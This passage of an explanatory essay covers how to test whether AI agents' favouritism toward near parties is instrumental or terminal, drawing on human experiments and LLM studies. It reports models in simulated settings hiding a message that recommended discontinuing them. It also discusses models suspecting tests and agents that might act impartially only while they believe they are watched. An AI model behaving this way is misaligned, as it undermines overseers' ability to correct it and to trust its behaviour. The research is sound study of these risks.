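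If the favouritism comes from misreading the task, the mistake should show up when the agent restates the task in its own words, and the favouritism should disappear once the tester corrects the mistake. But telling the agent to maximise the total good across both districts also tells it to be impartial, and a partial but obedient agent will comply. The tester should therefore run one version that explains the facts and leaves the choice to the agent, and another that states the wider aim. Favouritism in the second version can't come from uncertainty about that aim. If favouritism appears only in the first, the agent may have been unsure what the user wanted, or it may be partial but have followed the instruction in the second.

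### Incentives and other influences

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much such details affect what models do. They put 23 language models in 11 simulated settings, most of them office tasks such as drafting emails or filtering spam. Each setting gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model.

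The researchers varied 12 factors at random and collected 628,653 runs. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. These included a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and the goals of the people involved, human review of the model's actions, and whether the forbidden action would work. The other six included instructions to avoid misconduct, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text.

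To compare the two groups, they measured how much better a statistical model predicted behaviour when it included the strategic factors (A), the non-strategic factors (B) or both (C). The share of the explained behaviour due to strategic factors is

(A − B + C) / 2C

The strategic share averages what the strategic factors add on their own and what they add once the other factors are in the model. If the strategic factors add 60 on their own, the other factors add 50 on their own, and both groups together add 100, the strategic share is 55 per cent. Most of the 17 models with enough data had a share between 30 and 70 per cent, and overall the two groups of factors mattered about equally.

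AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that the exact split depends on which factors the researchers chose, and Järviniemi and colleagues call their classification a judgement call. But the finding is another reason to test local focus in many different scenarios, because details unrelated to a model's goals can change its behaviour.

AISI reports that stated goals and goal conflicts were the most influential strategic factors, each changing the rate of misconduct by a factor of roughly 1.5. A stated goal works much like an assigned role, so this result supports varying the assignment in a test of local focus.

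Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one setting, a user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase. Three recent Claude models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often held the email back and asked the user to clarify. Järviniemi and colleagues thought the models might simply have found it sensible to check.

The factor closest to a counterfactual test of local focus was whether the forbidden action would achieve anything. In one version, the user was due to meet the recipient of an email later that day, so the recipient could have learned the information even if the email was never sent. This factor had only a small effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues treat as some evidence that consequences were not the main influence on the models. However, the researchers did not measure whether the models understood that the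 action would fail, and often conveyed this more subtly than the goal conflicts. The models could therefore have noticed that the action was useless and been unaffected, or not noticed at all. The same ambiguity arises when an agent keeps supplying the near district after a flood.

### Approval and caution

An agent's favouritism may serve an aim that the tester never listed. An assistant that wants its user's approval might favour the near district because the user lives there. Its local focus would be instrumental to the wrong aim, and would persist even if the tester removed the near district's practical advantages.

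If an agent favours the near district to win approval, it should do so less when nobody will see its choice. The tester can tell the agent in half the cases that the user will review its decision, and in the other half that nobody will. If the agent favours the near district only when it expects a review, it is probably seeking approval or avoiding blame. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, the prospect of human review had weak and inconsistent effects on misconduct. That is a reason not to assume this motive is strong, although the study didn't measure favouritism or tell models what the user hoped to see.

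Caution about unfamiliar people can also look like partiality. Suppose the reported chance of delivery is 0.7 in both districts, give or take 0.05 in the near district and 0.15 in the far one. A cautious agent that plans for the bottom of each range compares 0.65 with 0.55. It switches to the far district only if a delivery there would do about 1.18 times as much good, even though it cares equally about both districts.

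Better information should reduce this kind of favouritism. If the tester narrows the far range to 0.05 without moving its midpoint, the cautious agent has no reason to prefer either district, while the partial agent still goes near. The tester can also include a nearby clinic the agent has never dealt with and a distant one it knows well. An agent that favours the distant clinic is responding to familiarity rather than location. But if the tester is studying closeness in the sense of familiarity, that comparison won't help, and the tester has to vary the quality of the information about each clinic instead.

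### Suspicion of a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may not believe any patients exist. It would then see no harm in sending medicine down a flooded road, and might stick with its usual choice or guess that the tester is checking its loyalty to its own district. For example, Gerson and Aditya built a guessing game whose code revealed where the answer was. Some models read the answer, but they may have thought finding it was part of the puzzle.

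Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often models said, without prompting, that they might be in a test. They could do this only for models whose reasoning they could read. The rates were highest among the Claude 4.5 models. A goal conflict or a threat to the model at most roughly doubled the odds of such a remark. Human review and the usefulness of the forbidden action affected these remarks by a similar amount, although they had little effect on misconduct.

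A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem for counterfactual tests, because making an action no longer useful may also change how much the situation looks like a test. The tester should record any remarks about being tested separately for each version, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. It also helps to vary suspicious details, such as a conveniently timed flood, independently of whether the near district is the better choice. If the favouritism depends on those details, the estimate of ω may not apply to ordinary use.

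### When favouritism vanishes

When favouritism disappears along with its usefulness, there may also be another explanation, such as a cue to be impartial in the new text. Suppose the announcement of the flood adds that every patient matters equally, and an agent with an ω of 1.3 then chooses the far district. The agent may be responding to that statement rather than to the flood. Järviniemi and colleagues found that telling models not to do things people would object to was among the strongest influences on misconduct, so a short instruction can hide a tendency that would return without it.

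The tester can vary the flood and the cue separately. With a 0.45 chance of a near delivery and a 0.5 chance of a far one, an impartial agent attempts the far delivery with or without the sentence about equality. The obedient but partial agent attempts the near delivery unless that sentence is included.

Chance can also make favouritism seem to weaken. Suppose an agent chooses the near district 70 per cent of the time whatever the circumstances. If a tester runs 50 scenarios ten times each, one or two will probably show ten near choices out of ten by luck. If the tester then adds a flood to those scenarios and runs each one ten more times, the agent will probably choose the near district about seven times, even if the flood has no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues faced a similar risk because misconduct was so rare that they had to adjust their settings to produce it. They tried these adjustments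 on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. A tester can also guard against this by discarding the runs used to select a scenario and measuring its baseline again.

Finally, an agent that suspects a test may choose the far district because it expects the tester to approve. The reversed case will expose an agent that always does this, but a capable agent could work out the impartial answer in every version and give it for as long as it thinks it is being tested. To tell it apart from an impartial agent, the tester would need evidence from ordinary use, such as records of how the agent divided supplies before and after a road closed.

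## How the question has been tested in people

Psychologists and economists have studied for decades why people favour their friends and their own groups. Their experiments resemble a counterfactual test in that they remove a possible reason for the favouritism, but that reason is usually selfish, such as the hope of a returned favour. If the favouritism then disappears, it probably served the giver's own interests, which may differ from everyone's welfare. Most of the experiments also use separate choices to measure what a person gives up for a near recipient and for a far one, so the two never compete for the same money.

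### Friends and strangers

Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, separated general generosity from two reasons for giving more to friends. One is extra altruism towards them, which they call directed altruism, and the other is the expectation of future dealings. They mapped friendships among Harvard undergraduates by offering students a small payment whenever a friend they listed also listed them. Months later, 193 students divided 50 tokens between themselves and an unnamed student from their dormitory. Most then did the same with named students, who ranged from a direct friend to people several links away in the network.

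Givers made each choice under two conditions. In the secret condition, neither side learned which of the giver's choices had determined the payment. In the revealed condition, both did, so the recipient could later return the favour. The value of a gift also varied. In one version, each token was worth 10 cents to the giver and 30 cents to the recipient, so a gift tripled in value. Another version swapped these amounts, so a gift shrank to a third of its value. The table gives the average number of tokens passed.

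| Recipient | Gift triples, secret | Gift triples, revealed | Gift shrinks, secret | Gift shrinks, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct friend | 19.19 | 24.32 | 8.03 | 10.52 |
| Friend of a friend | 16.80 | 21.67 | 7.28 | 9.88 |
| Three links away | 15.14 | 19.79 | 5.66 | 9.18 |
| Four links away | 12.20 | 14.80 | 6.15 | 10.15 |
| Nameless student | 17.42 | 19.87 | 8.31 | 9.62 |

Students gave more to friends than to distant students even in secret, so the hope of a return can't explain all the favouritism. Revealing the choice widened the gap when gifts gained value, but not when they lost it. Leider and colleagues explain this as trading favours. Two friends who take turns giving both gain if each gift triples in value, but both lose if it shrinks. A wish to look generous would have widened the gap in either case. Revealing the choice also had a larger effect between students with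 more friends in common, who could lose those friendships too if they failed to repay.

The main result is that directed altruism raised giving to friends by 52 per cent and future dealings raised it by another 24 per cent. The first figure is easy to misread because it expresses the gap between gifts to friends and gifts to distant named students as a percentage of what nameless students received. The gap was about 9 tokens, as estimated by a statistical model that allows for the many gifts of zero, and nameless students received 17.42 tokens. Friends actually received only about 10 per cent more than nameless students, and slightly less when gifts lost value. Leider and colleagues note the generosity to nameless students as a curiosity. It suggests that givers may have held back from distant people whose names they knew, as well as being kinder to friends.

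A second game allows a rough estimate of ω. Each student had $45 and stated the most she would pay for another student to receive $30. The computer drew a price at random, and she paid it only if it was no higher than her limit, so she gained nothing by misstating the limit. When the choice was secret, the average limit was $12.77 for a friend, $7.68 for a student four links away and $9.52 for a nameless student. Dividing the first figure by each of the others gives an ω of about 1.7 relative to the distant student and 1.3 relative to the nameless one. Among students in the revealed condition, limits were 14 per cent higher for friends and 15 per cent higher for distant students, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Individual limits varied widely, and a fifth of the students would pay nothing to help a nameless partner.

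The main objection is that secrecy removes only one of the instrumental reasons. Students probably know more about whether a friend needs money, and they may be repaying an old kindness. They could also tell the friend about the gift afterwards. Leider and colleagues made this difficult, because a giver in the first game made 36 choices without learning which one counted, and a recipient in the second couldn't check who had helped. They had no comparable control for knowledge or gratitude, so part of that 1.7 could still be instrumental.

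*Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (2024) comes closer to the medicine example because its participants split resources between two other people, one close to them and one distant. They kept nothing, so they had less reason to consider their own gain. The 59 altruistic kidney donors were more likely than the 71 controls to split the resources evenly. But an even split of a fixed sum is weak evidence of impartiality, and the test would have been more informative if a small part of whatever went to the close person had been lost.

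### Groups formed on an arbitrary basis

The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues excluded the knowledge, affection and past obligations that come with friendship by studying minimal groups, which experimenters form arbitrarily from people with no shared history. Participants still allocated more to their own group. According to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, they even turned down larger rewards for their own group to keep it ahead of the other one. Someone who only wanted the most for everyone, or even for their own group, would not have done that.

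Psychologists disagree about the cause of this favouritism, and *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* describes the two main theories. According to social identity theory, the favouritism is a terminal preference, because people who identify with a group come to share its interests and want to help its members as they would want to help themselves. According to bounded generalized reciprocity, the theory of Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, it is instrumental to the giver's own interests, because people believe that favours circulate within a group and that generous members will receive them in turn.

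If Yamagishi is right, the favouritism should disappear when the group can't reward it. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* reviews an early test by Karp and colleagues. In the usual procedure, participants allocate money to one another. Karp and colleagues added a condition in which the allocator received a fixed payment. Participants favoured their own group under the usual procedure but not when their payment was fixed.

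Later experiments compared common knowledge, where both people know each other's group, with unilateral knowledge, where only the giver knows the other's group and so can't earn a reputation for supporting her own side. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, made this comparison in a dictator game, where the recipient has no way to respond. The results supported their theory, which predicted favouritism only under common knowledge, over a rival theory that predicted it in both conditions.

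*Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity* used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses between cooperating for the benefit of the pair and keeping more for herself. The 89 participants moved after a partner who had already cooperated fully. They favoured their own group only when the partner knew which group they belonged to, even though they could not change the partner's move.

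These results could also reflect the giver's wish not to disappoint a recipient who knows they belong to the same group and may expect better treatment because of it. When only the giver knows that they share a group, this motive is removed along with any concern for reputation. The experiments are therefore evidence against an unconditional preference for group members, but they don't show that people expect a reward.

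No reward was likely, because the encounters were brief and the groups were invented. Yamagishi and Mifune call their explanation the "group heuristic", and under it the favouritism resembles a cached policy. People may have learned or inherited a tendency to be generous when others can see which group they belong to, and this tendency may operate even in a laboratory where it earns them nothing. The policy would be more sophisticated than "send to the nearest district", because it responds to what the recipient knows.

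The wider literature suggests that some favouritism remains even when people's results don't depend on one another's choices. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis, found an effect size of d = 0.19 in such situations, which include dictator games, and 0.42 in situations where results do depend on one another's choices, such as social dilemmas. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If gifts follow a bell curve, a d of 0.19 puts the average gift to a member of one's own group at about the 58th percentile of gifts to outsiders, and 0.42 puts it at about the 66th. Favouritism was also stronger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did, as Yamagishi's theory predicts.

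That 0.19 can't be attributed to terminal partiality alone, because a dictator may still care about her reputation if the recipient knows her group. But effects this small are easy to miss. Detecting a d of 0.19 with 80 per cent power takes about 435 people in each of two separate groups, or about 220 in total if everyone deals with both kinds of recipient and their two choices correlate at 0.5. An experiment with 89 participants could therefore find no effect under unilateral knowledge even if a weak preference remained.

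*Group membership team preferences and expectations* tested the idea in a prisoner's dilemma with several levels of cooperation. Sharing a group increased cooperation consistently only when membership was common knowledge. When knowledge was one-sided, the effect was "unsystematic", whereas Yamagishi's theory implies no effect at all. The researchers also tried three ways of creating groups, one of which produced no sense of group identity. A tester who finds no favouritism should therefore check that the participants regarded the group as theirs.

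Dunham (2018) takes the opposite side in *Mere Membership*. He reviews evidence that children show many biases towards their own group from an early age on the basis of membership alone, and argues that rich social learning can't explain this. Because favouritism appears so early, it is less likely to come from learning the benefits of reciprocity through experience. But people could still inherit an expectation that their own group will return favours, so the age at which favouritism appears can't settle whether a preference or a belief produces it.

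### Dislike and mistaken beliefs

Economists draw a similar distinction when they study discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, people treat members of a group worse because they dislike or care less about them. In statistical discrimination, they do so because of what they believe about the group, for example that its members rarely repay loans. In the medicine example, ω corresponds to a taste, and the estimates of probability and benefit correspond to beliefs.

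Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Discrimination in a Segmented Society*, separated instrumental from terminal focus among Israeli Jews by comparing different games. In a trust game, a sender can pass money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the experimenter triples the money, a sender who cares only about her own earnings gains by sending when she expects more than a third of the tripled sum back. If she expects 40 per cent back from one group and 30 per cent from another, she will send everything to the first and nothing to the second, even if she dislikes neither group.

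In a dictator game the receiver returns nothing, so beliefs about repayment no longer matter. Senders in the trust game systematically mistrusted men of Eastern origin, but Fershtman and Gneezy found no sign of dislike in the dictator game and concluded that the discrimination came from mistaken stereotypes. They also ran an ultimatum game, in which the receiver can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. A different stereotype reversed the direction of the discrimination in that game, which would be odd if the cause were a general dislike.

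This design works without correcting anyone's beliefs, unlike a test that announces new conditions. Fershtman and Gneezy didn't need to persuade anyone that men of Eastern origin were trustworthy, because trustworthiness didn't matter in the dictator game.

Other beliefs could still affect the result. A giver who thinks one group is poorer may give it more, which could conceal a dislike. People may also avoid discriminating in a game where it would be obvious. *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?* (Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat, 2026) therefore used a wider set of games with a large random sample of Jewish Israelis. The participants' partners included women, Arabs, ultra-Orthodox Jews and Mizrahi Jews, whose families come from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants played a dictator game, a trust game and a competence game, which measured beliefs about the partner's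 ability. Someone may trust a partner's honesty and still doubt her skill, just as an agent may believe a far clinic's reports but doubt that it can administer the medicine.

A trust game alone can't show why people treat others differently depending on how close they are, even when closeness is geographic. In *A city-wide experiment on trust discrimination*, Falk and Zehnder (2013) ran a trust experiment with about 1,000 inhabitants of Zurich, in which first movers could base their investments on the district where the recipient lived. First movers invested different amounts in different districts, but that could reflect beliefs about who repays, attachment to particular districts, or both.

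In a later study with Verboven, Fershtman and Gneezy added recipients whose group the giver didn't know. In Belgium, Flemish and Walloon participants treated their own group like anonymous people and the other group worse. In Israel, ultra-Orthodox Jews treated secular people like anonymous ones and favoured their own group. Comparing only near and far recipients would miss this difference. If gifts reflect the weight each recipient gets, giving 10 to one's own group and 8 to the other implies an ω of 1.25, whether anonymous people get 10 or 8. The Harvard students' secret gifts look more like the Belgian pattern. However, Balliet and colleagues found that across studies discrimination came from favouring one's own group, with little sign of hostility to outsiders.

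### Helping as an ultimate goal

The psychologist Daniel Batson asked whether people who help others can ever have the other person's welfare as their ultimate goal, or whether that goal is always some benefit to themselves (*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, National Humanities Center, 2009). His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling empathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person (Batson and Shaw, *Evidence for Altruism*, 1991).

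People might instead help because watching someone suffer is unpleasant and they want it to stop. *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981) tested this with female students who watched another young woman receive electric shocks and could offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The researchers varied how much empathy the students felt and how easily they could escape. In the easy-escape condition, a student who refused to help didn't have to keep watching, so leaving would relieve her distress as well as helping would, and she would avoid the shocks.

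People who help only to get an outcome should switch to another option once it guarantees that outcome, as in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. Students who felt little empathy tended to leave when they could. Those who felt a lot of empathy mostly stayed and helped, so relief from the sight of suffering was not their main reason. The experiments were small, however, with 44 students reported in the abstract and four conditions.

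Escaping from the room doesn't remove every selfish reason to help. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists several others, including pride in being kind, the admiration of others, and the wish to avoid guilt or shame. A student could leave the victim behind and still feel guilty. Batson's programme tested such motives separately. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) examined whether people help in order to share the other person's relief. In the first of its three experiments, only some participants expected to hear whether the person they helped had improved. If shared joy were the goal, people who felt empathy should have lost interest in helping when they would never hear the result. None of the three experiments produced the results that explanation predicted.

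This method excludes one motive at a time, and a critic can always propose another. It can also miss that a helper is selfish if the helper has two selfish reasons and either would be enough, as with the truck and the storage space.

A deeper objection is that empathy may blur the distinction between the helper and the person in need. If the helper's sense of self extends to the other person, then by helping she is still looking after herself, and giving her an escape route would not change that. Researchers who study groups use a similar idea. *Effects of Ingroup Identification on Ingroup Favouritism during Fairness Norm Enforcement* defines identification with a group as the degree to which a person includes the group in the self.

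A helper who merged completely with another person would value a dollar for that person as much as a dollar of her own. The Harvard students valued a friend's dollar at only about 43 cents, since they would pay $12.77 on average to give a friend $30. Partial merging is harder to rule out, because it predicts the same choices as caring about the friend less than oneself. That difficulty matters less for a test of local focus than it did for Batson. Someone who gives her neighbours extra weight because she sees them as part of herself will leave the far patients just as badly off as someone who does so for the neighbours' own sake.

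Batson's experiments also did not test partiality, because there was only one person to help. A student who took the shocks for the victim's sake might have done the same for anyone, or only for someone she felt close to.

### Adapting the designs for AI agents

Several of these designs would work on an AI agent with few changes. A tester can pair a game in which the recipient's response matters with one in which it doesn't, include a recipient whose group or location is unknown, and vary how much value a gift gains or loses before it arrives. Giving information to only one party is easier than with people, because the tester controls every message each party receives. The same model can also face both conditions in separate conversations without remembering the first, whereas a person who has just given in secret may want to be consistent when choosing in public.

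Tests that use money are harder to adapt to language models. A gift in a dictator game is informative because the giver could have kept the cash and spent it. A language model asked to divide $10 between itself and a stranger gives up nothing it is known to want, so a generous split is weak evidence of how it weighs others' interests. The test avoids this problem and measures ω more directly if the agent instead allocates resources between two other parties, as the kidney donors did.

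The effect of promising anonymity also depends on whether the participant believes the promise. The students in Leider and colleagues' study could reasonably believe that a friend would never find out what they gave. An AI agent may have learned that developers read its output and that behaviour they dislike can lead to retraining, so a promise that nobody will ever know its choice is hard to believe. A promise only that the near clinic won't learn who sent the medicine is more credible, but it doesn't remove any concern the agent has about the developer's opinion.

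Testers can adapt the easy-escape condition without assuming that the agent feels distress. Suppose a near clinic keeps sending requests, and the agent may be supplying it only to clear them from its queue. The tester can let the agent close the requests without sending anything. If it still sends medicine to the clinic, clearing the queue wasn't its reason, though it could be following a habit or giving the near patients extra weight.

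## What tests of AI agents have found

No published experiment appears to fully test whether an AI agent's local focus is instrumental or terminal. A full test would have to identify the wider aim the favouritism might serve, show that the agent favours those near it to begin with, make the favouritism bad for that aim while changing nothing else, and check that the agent believes the change. *Instrumental Choices* used the right kind of control, comparing a useful shortcut with a useless one, but its tasks didn't involve favouring anyone. Other studies have measured how agents treat members of their own group, agents with similar backgrounds, or colleagues they have worked with, and a few have removed one possible reason for the favouritism. Most of these studies concern how AI agents treat one another, so the results may not apply to an assistant's loyalty to its user or developer.

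### Choosing partners by colour

An agent's aim is easiest to know when researchers train it from scratch, because they write its reward. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents this way in a simulated boat race. Six players crossed a river in two-seat boats to collect apples, which gave them reward. Each player could paddle, which was fast if the partner paddled too, or flail, which was slow but didn't depend on the partner. A player who paddled also lost half a point if the partner flailed, so players did best with a partner who paddled.

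Players could see each other's colour, purple or teal, and a badge unique to each player. In biased training populations, colour roughly predicted who would paddle. The badge let an agent remember how a particular partner had behaved. An agent that chose by colour because colour predicted paddling was practising statistical discrimination rather than preferring a colour for its own sake.

In a simple model from the paper, agents that rely on colour to choose partners earn fewer points than agents that rely on behaviour. Two cooperating partners earn 3 points each, cooperating with someone who doesn't cooperate earns nothing, and half the players of the preferred colour cooperate. Over eight races, an agent that picks by colour and never reacts to its partner's behaviour earns 12 points on average, out of a possible 24. If it drops partners who don't cooperate but still picks replacements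 by colour, it averages about 21. If it watches everyone during the first race and then picks only cooperators, it averages 22.5.

All the trained agents nevertheless relied substantially on colour. Agents with recurrent neural networks, which can carry information forward from earlier moments, relied on it less, as did agents from less biased training populations. The researchers had not rewarded any agent for choosing a colour, so the preference must have begun as a means of getting apples. It persisted even though better information was available, and a tester who saw only that persistence might have concluded that the agents valued the colour for its own sake.

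This study meets the first requirement better than any of the language-model studies, although an agent doesn't always learn to value exactly what its training rewards. It still falls some way short of testing local focus, because the aim was each agent's own reward rather than everyone's welfare, and the favoured colour didn't have to be the agent's own.

### Favouring a group when it costs the giver nothing

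Researchers have also given language models the minimal-group task that psychologists use with people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, sorted 64 agents into two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, and giving one recipient more always meant giving the other less. The task had three versions, called double-penalty, equal-penalty and half-penalty. Judging by the names, each point gained by the agent's own group took two points, one point or half a point from the other group.

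When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group in all three versions. The double-penalty result is the most interesting because favouritism there lowers the total. An agent maximising the total would have shifted towards the other group. However, nobody had asked the agents to do this, and when both recipients came from the same group, they mostly chose options near the middle. They seem to have aimed for equal shares, so the size of the shift can't be converted into an ω.

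The favouritism disappeared when the agents learned that the other group was entirely human, and returned when they were unsure whether it was. Wang and colleagues think the models have absorbed a norm of treating people fairly, which suppresses their bias when they believe they are dealing with people. The models may instead treat humans fairly because they expect their developers to look closely at how they do so. The experiment can't distinguish a norm from a wish for approval, and neither explanation shows what purpose the favouritism towards other AI agents served.

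### Adding a cost to the giver

In the preprint *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (October 2026) argues that studies of this kind measure the wrong thing. An agent may favour its group because of the label in the prompt or because of how the group's members have behaved, and earlier studies had not separated the two. In every published minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find, the decider also lost nothing by its choice of allocation.

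Chen put eight agents into a small society and split them into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log recorded what the agent gave and received, and which group everyone belonged to. Each agent then made a series of choices, each in a separate conversation with no memory of the others. The choices were in matched pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent could see the group labels or the log. Chen ran about 4,400 of these societies on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

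Favouritism here means the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other. Chen calculates two effects from it:

label effect = favouritism with labels and no history − favouritism with neither

history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels alone

The agent had to give away all ten points in one version of the task and could keep as many as it liked in the other. This change reversed the apparent cause of the favouritism. When GPT-4.1 mini had to give away every point, it had a label effect of 6.2 points and a history effect of 0.4. When it could keep points, the label effect fell to 1.8 and the history effect rose to 3.8. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect in the first version, the median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2.

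The fall looks bigger in points than as a ratio. In one set of trials, agents that could keep points kept about four of the ten, and the label effect was about 2.6 points. If agents showed no favouritism without labels, they gave about 4.3 of the remaining six points to their own group and 1.7 to the other. Their own group still got about two and a half times as much as the other, compared with four times as much when an agent splits ten points 8 to 2.

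It is also unclear whether giving up points, like giving up money in a dictator game, matters to a language model. Chen changed the prompt in which giving required no sacrifice, one phrase at a time. Deleting a sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, although giving still required no sacrifice. Adding the option to keep points cut the share to zero. At least part of the label effect therefore came from how the models interpreted the task, and adding a third option may change that interpretation whether or not points matter to the model.

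In a test of local focus, the important loss is the far beneficiary's, not the giver's. A tester could keep Chen's comparison to check for effects of wording, but would also need a version in which favouring the near group leaves the two groups worse off in total.

### The effect of shared history

Once agents could keep points, history mattered more than the label. The history effect was positive for 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and between about 3.5 and 8 points for 11 of them. It grew with the number of rounds and then levelled off. For two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, it stopped growing after only two rounds, while for others it was still growing after ten.

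History also made agents more generous. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without it and no more than 2.8 with it. Some of the history effect could therefore come from agents having more points to hand out, but not all of it can, because several models gave their own group all the points they handed out.

The effect extended to strangers. Chen added a line to the log saying that two newcomers, one from each group, had joined and had not yet dealt with anyone. Agents with a history still favoured the newcomer from their own group, by about 3.5 points on GPT-4.1 mini. Repaying a particular agent's past kindness can't explain that result.

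Some favouritism remained when Chen hid the group labels, but the agents could still recognise individuals by name and look up their groups in the log. Earlier researchers had taken such results as evidence of a lasting bias. Another control gave the same two candidates unfamiliar names, with the labels still hidden, and favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it dropped from 6.58 points to 0.11. With the labels visible, new names made no difference on 11 of the 15, so the agents needed either a known individual or a group label to favour anyone.

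Chen also tested what happens when an agent changes group, much like moving the depot in the medicine example. Chen continued each agent's history in several versions, including some in which the agent had joined another group. The agent then divided points between two strangers, one with its old label and one with its new one. On 14 of the 15 models, it favoured the stranger with the new label, by 9.8 points on Terra. The models differed in how they treated old colleagues. Luna still favoured those who had treated it well, while Terra favoured members of its new group. Shared labels and personal history can therefore lead the same agent to favour different recipients, so a tester who moved an agent to a new team would need to measure the effects of both.

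### Scripted histories

To find out what agents were learning from their history, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with scripts. In the polarised script, each group favoured itself, and in the egalitarian script, everyone split the points evenly. In a third script, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured itself, but the insider the agent later had to consider had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. The table gives favouritism in points out of ten for six of the models. The agents could keep points, and Chen hid the candidates' labels.

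| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

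After the egalitarian script, favouritism fell to 1.6 points or less on every model. It reversed on every model when the agent had seen its own group favour the other side. An agent that gave its own group a fixed extra weight would have favoured that group after all of these scripts. When a person's record conflicted with the group's, the four smallest OpenAI models relied on the group's record and the other eleven models relied on the person's.

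Results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, show why a tester needs more than one setting. In live play it looked impartial, splitting the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. After the polarised script, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Chen then showed it only half of that script at a time. It favoured its own group by 0.2 points when it saw only its own past allocations, and by 5.0 when it saw only the other agents' allocations. Chen concludes that Astra had looked impartial because every agent in its live societies was a copy of Astra. They all opened with even splits, so an even split was the only norm any of them saw.

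Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but it was much less willing to copy favouritism, scoring only 0.83 after the polarised script. It followed its group when the group was generous to outsiders, and it repaid a generous outsider. Chen reads this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. Of the models in the study, Opus 5.5 comes closest to behaving impartially under pressure, but it still gave outsiders 3 points more when its colleagues did, which an impartial agent would have no reason to do.

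### Conformity or expected favours

Chen infers that the favouritism is conformity. In this account, agents do what they have seen their group do, extend it to strangers who carry the group's label, and make exceptions for individuals whose record they can track. The reversal is strong evidence against the rival explanation that models simply reproduce descriptions of human group bias from their training data, because a model doing that would not favour the other group.

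Chen also used the explanation to predict behaviour in new situations. In one, two members of an agent's own group took points from it and the rest of the group went along with it. As predicted, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the agent's favouritism better than an apology or the return of the points. On Terra, favouritism 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended was 2.3 points if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. One prediction failed. Chen expected an agent that saw a member of its group win a prize and share it to become more generous to the whole group, but it became more generous only to the winner.

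Expected favours could explain many of the same results. An agent that hopes to receive points later has more to gain from staying on good terms with its group if members have been giving to one another than if they have been giving to the other side. A reprimand gives the agent reason to expect better treatment from its group in future. When Chen offered agents a free move to a richer group, very few accepted, and those that stayed often said their own group had repaid their support. This explanation is close to Yamagishi's account of group favouritism in people.

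Nothing followed the final choices, so a favour could not have paid off. But the agent had just read a log of ten rounds, sometimes with newcomers joining, and might well have expected the society to continue. The study would separate the two explanations better if it told the agent that the society was about to end and that nobody would see its choice. The favouritism should then persist if the agent was conforming, but fall if it was hoping for repayment.

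Neither explanation shows whether the favouritism serves an impartial aim. Chen didn't give the agents any wider aim, and a point was worth the same to either recipient. An impartial agent would have been indifferent between them, so it could have followed the local custom without lowering the total. Even the 9-point gaps on Terra show only whom it favours when nothing but its own points is at stake, not that it would harm outsiders to help its own group.

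The study meets the second requirement, a clear baseline, and it is more careful than earlier work in removing possible reasons for favouritism one at a time. It didn't check what the agents believed about future rounds. It did compare what they said with what they did, and the two sometimes disagreed. In societies with three groups, after another group had mistreated theirs, no agents running on GPT-4.1 or Astra said they wanted to leave, but all of them gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when they had the chance.

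Other reasons for caution are that most comparisons used only four to eight societies per model, fifteen of the eighteen models came from one company, and no other group has yet replicated the results. The prompt's wording also changed the size of the effect a good deal. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.8 points to about zero. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for the nine models that showed the effect under every wording.

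### Agreeing with similar agents

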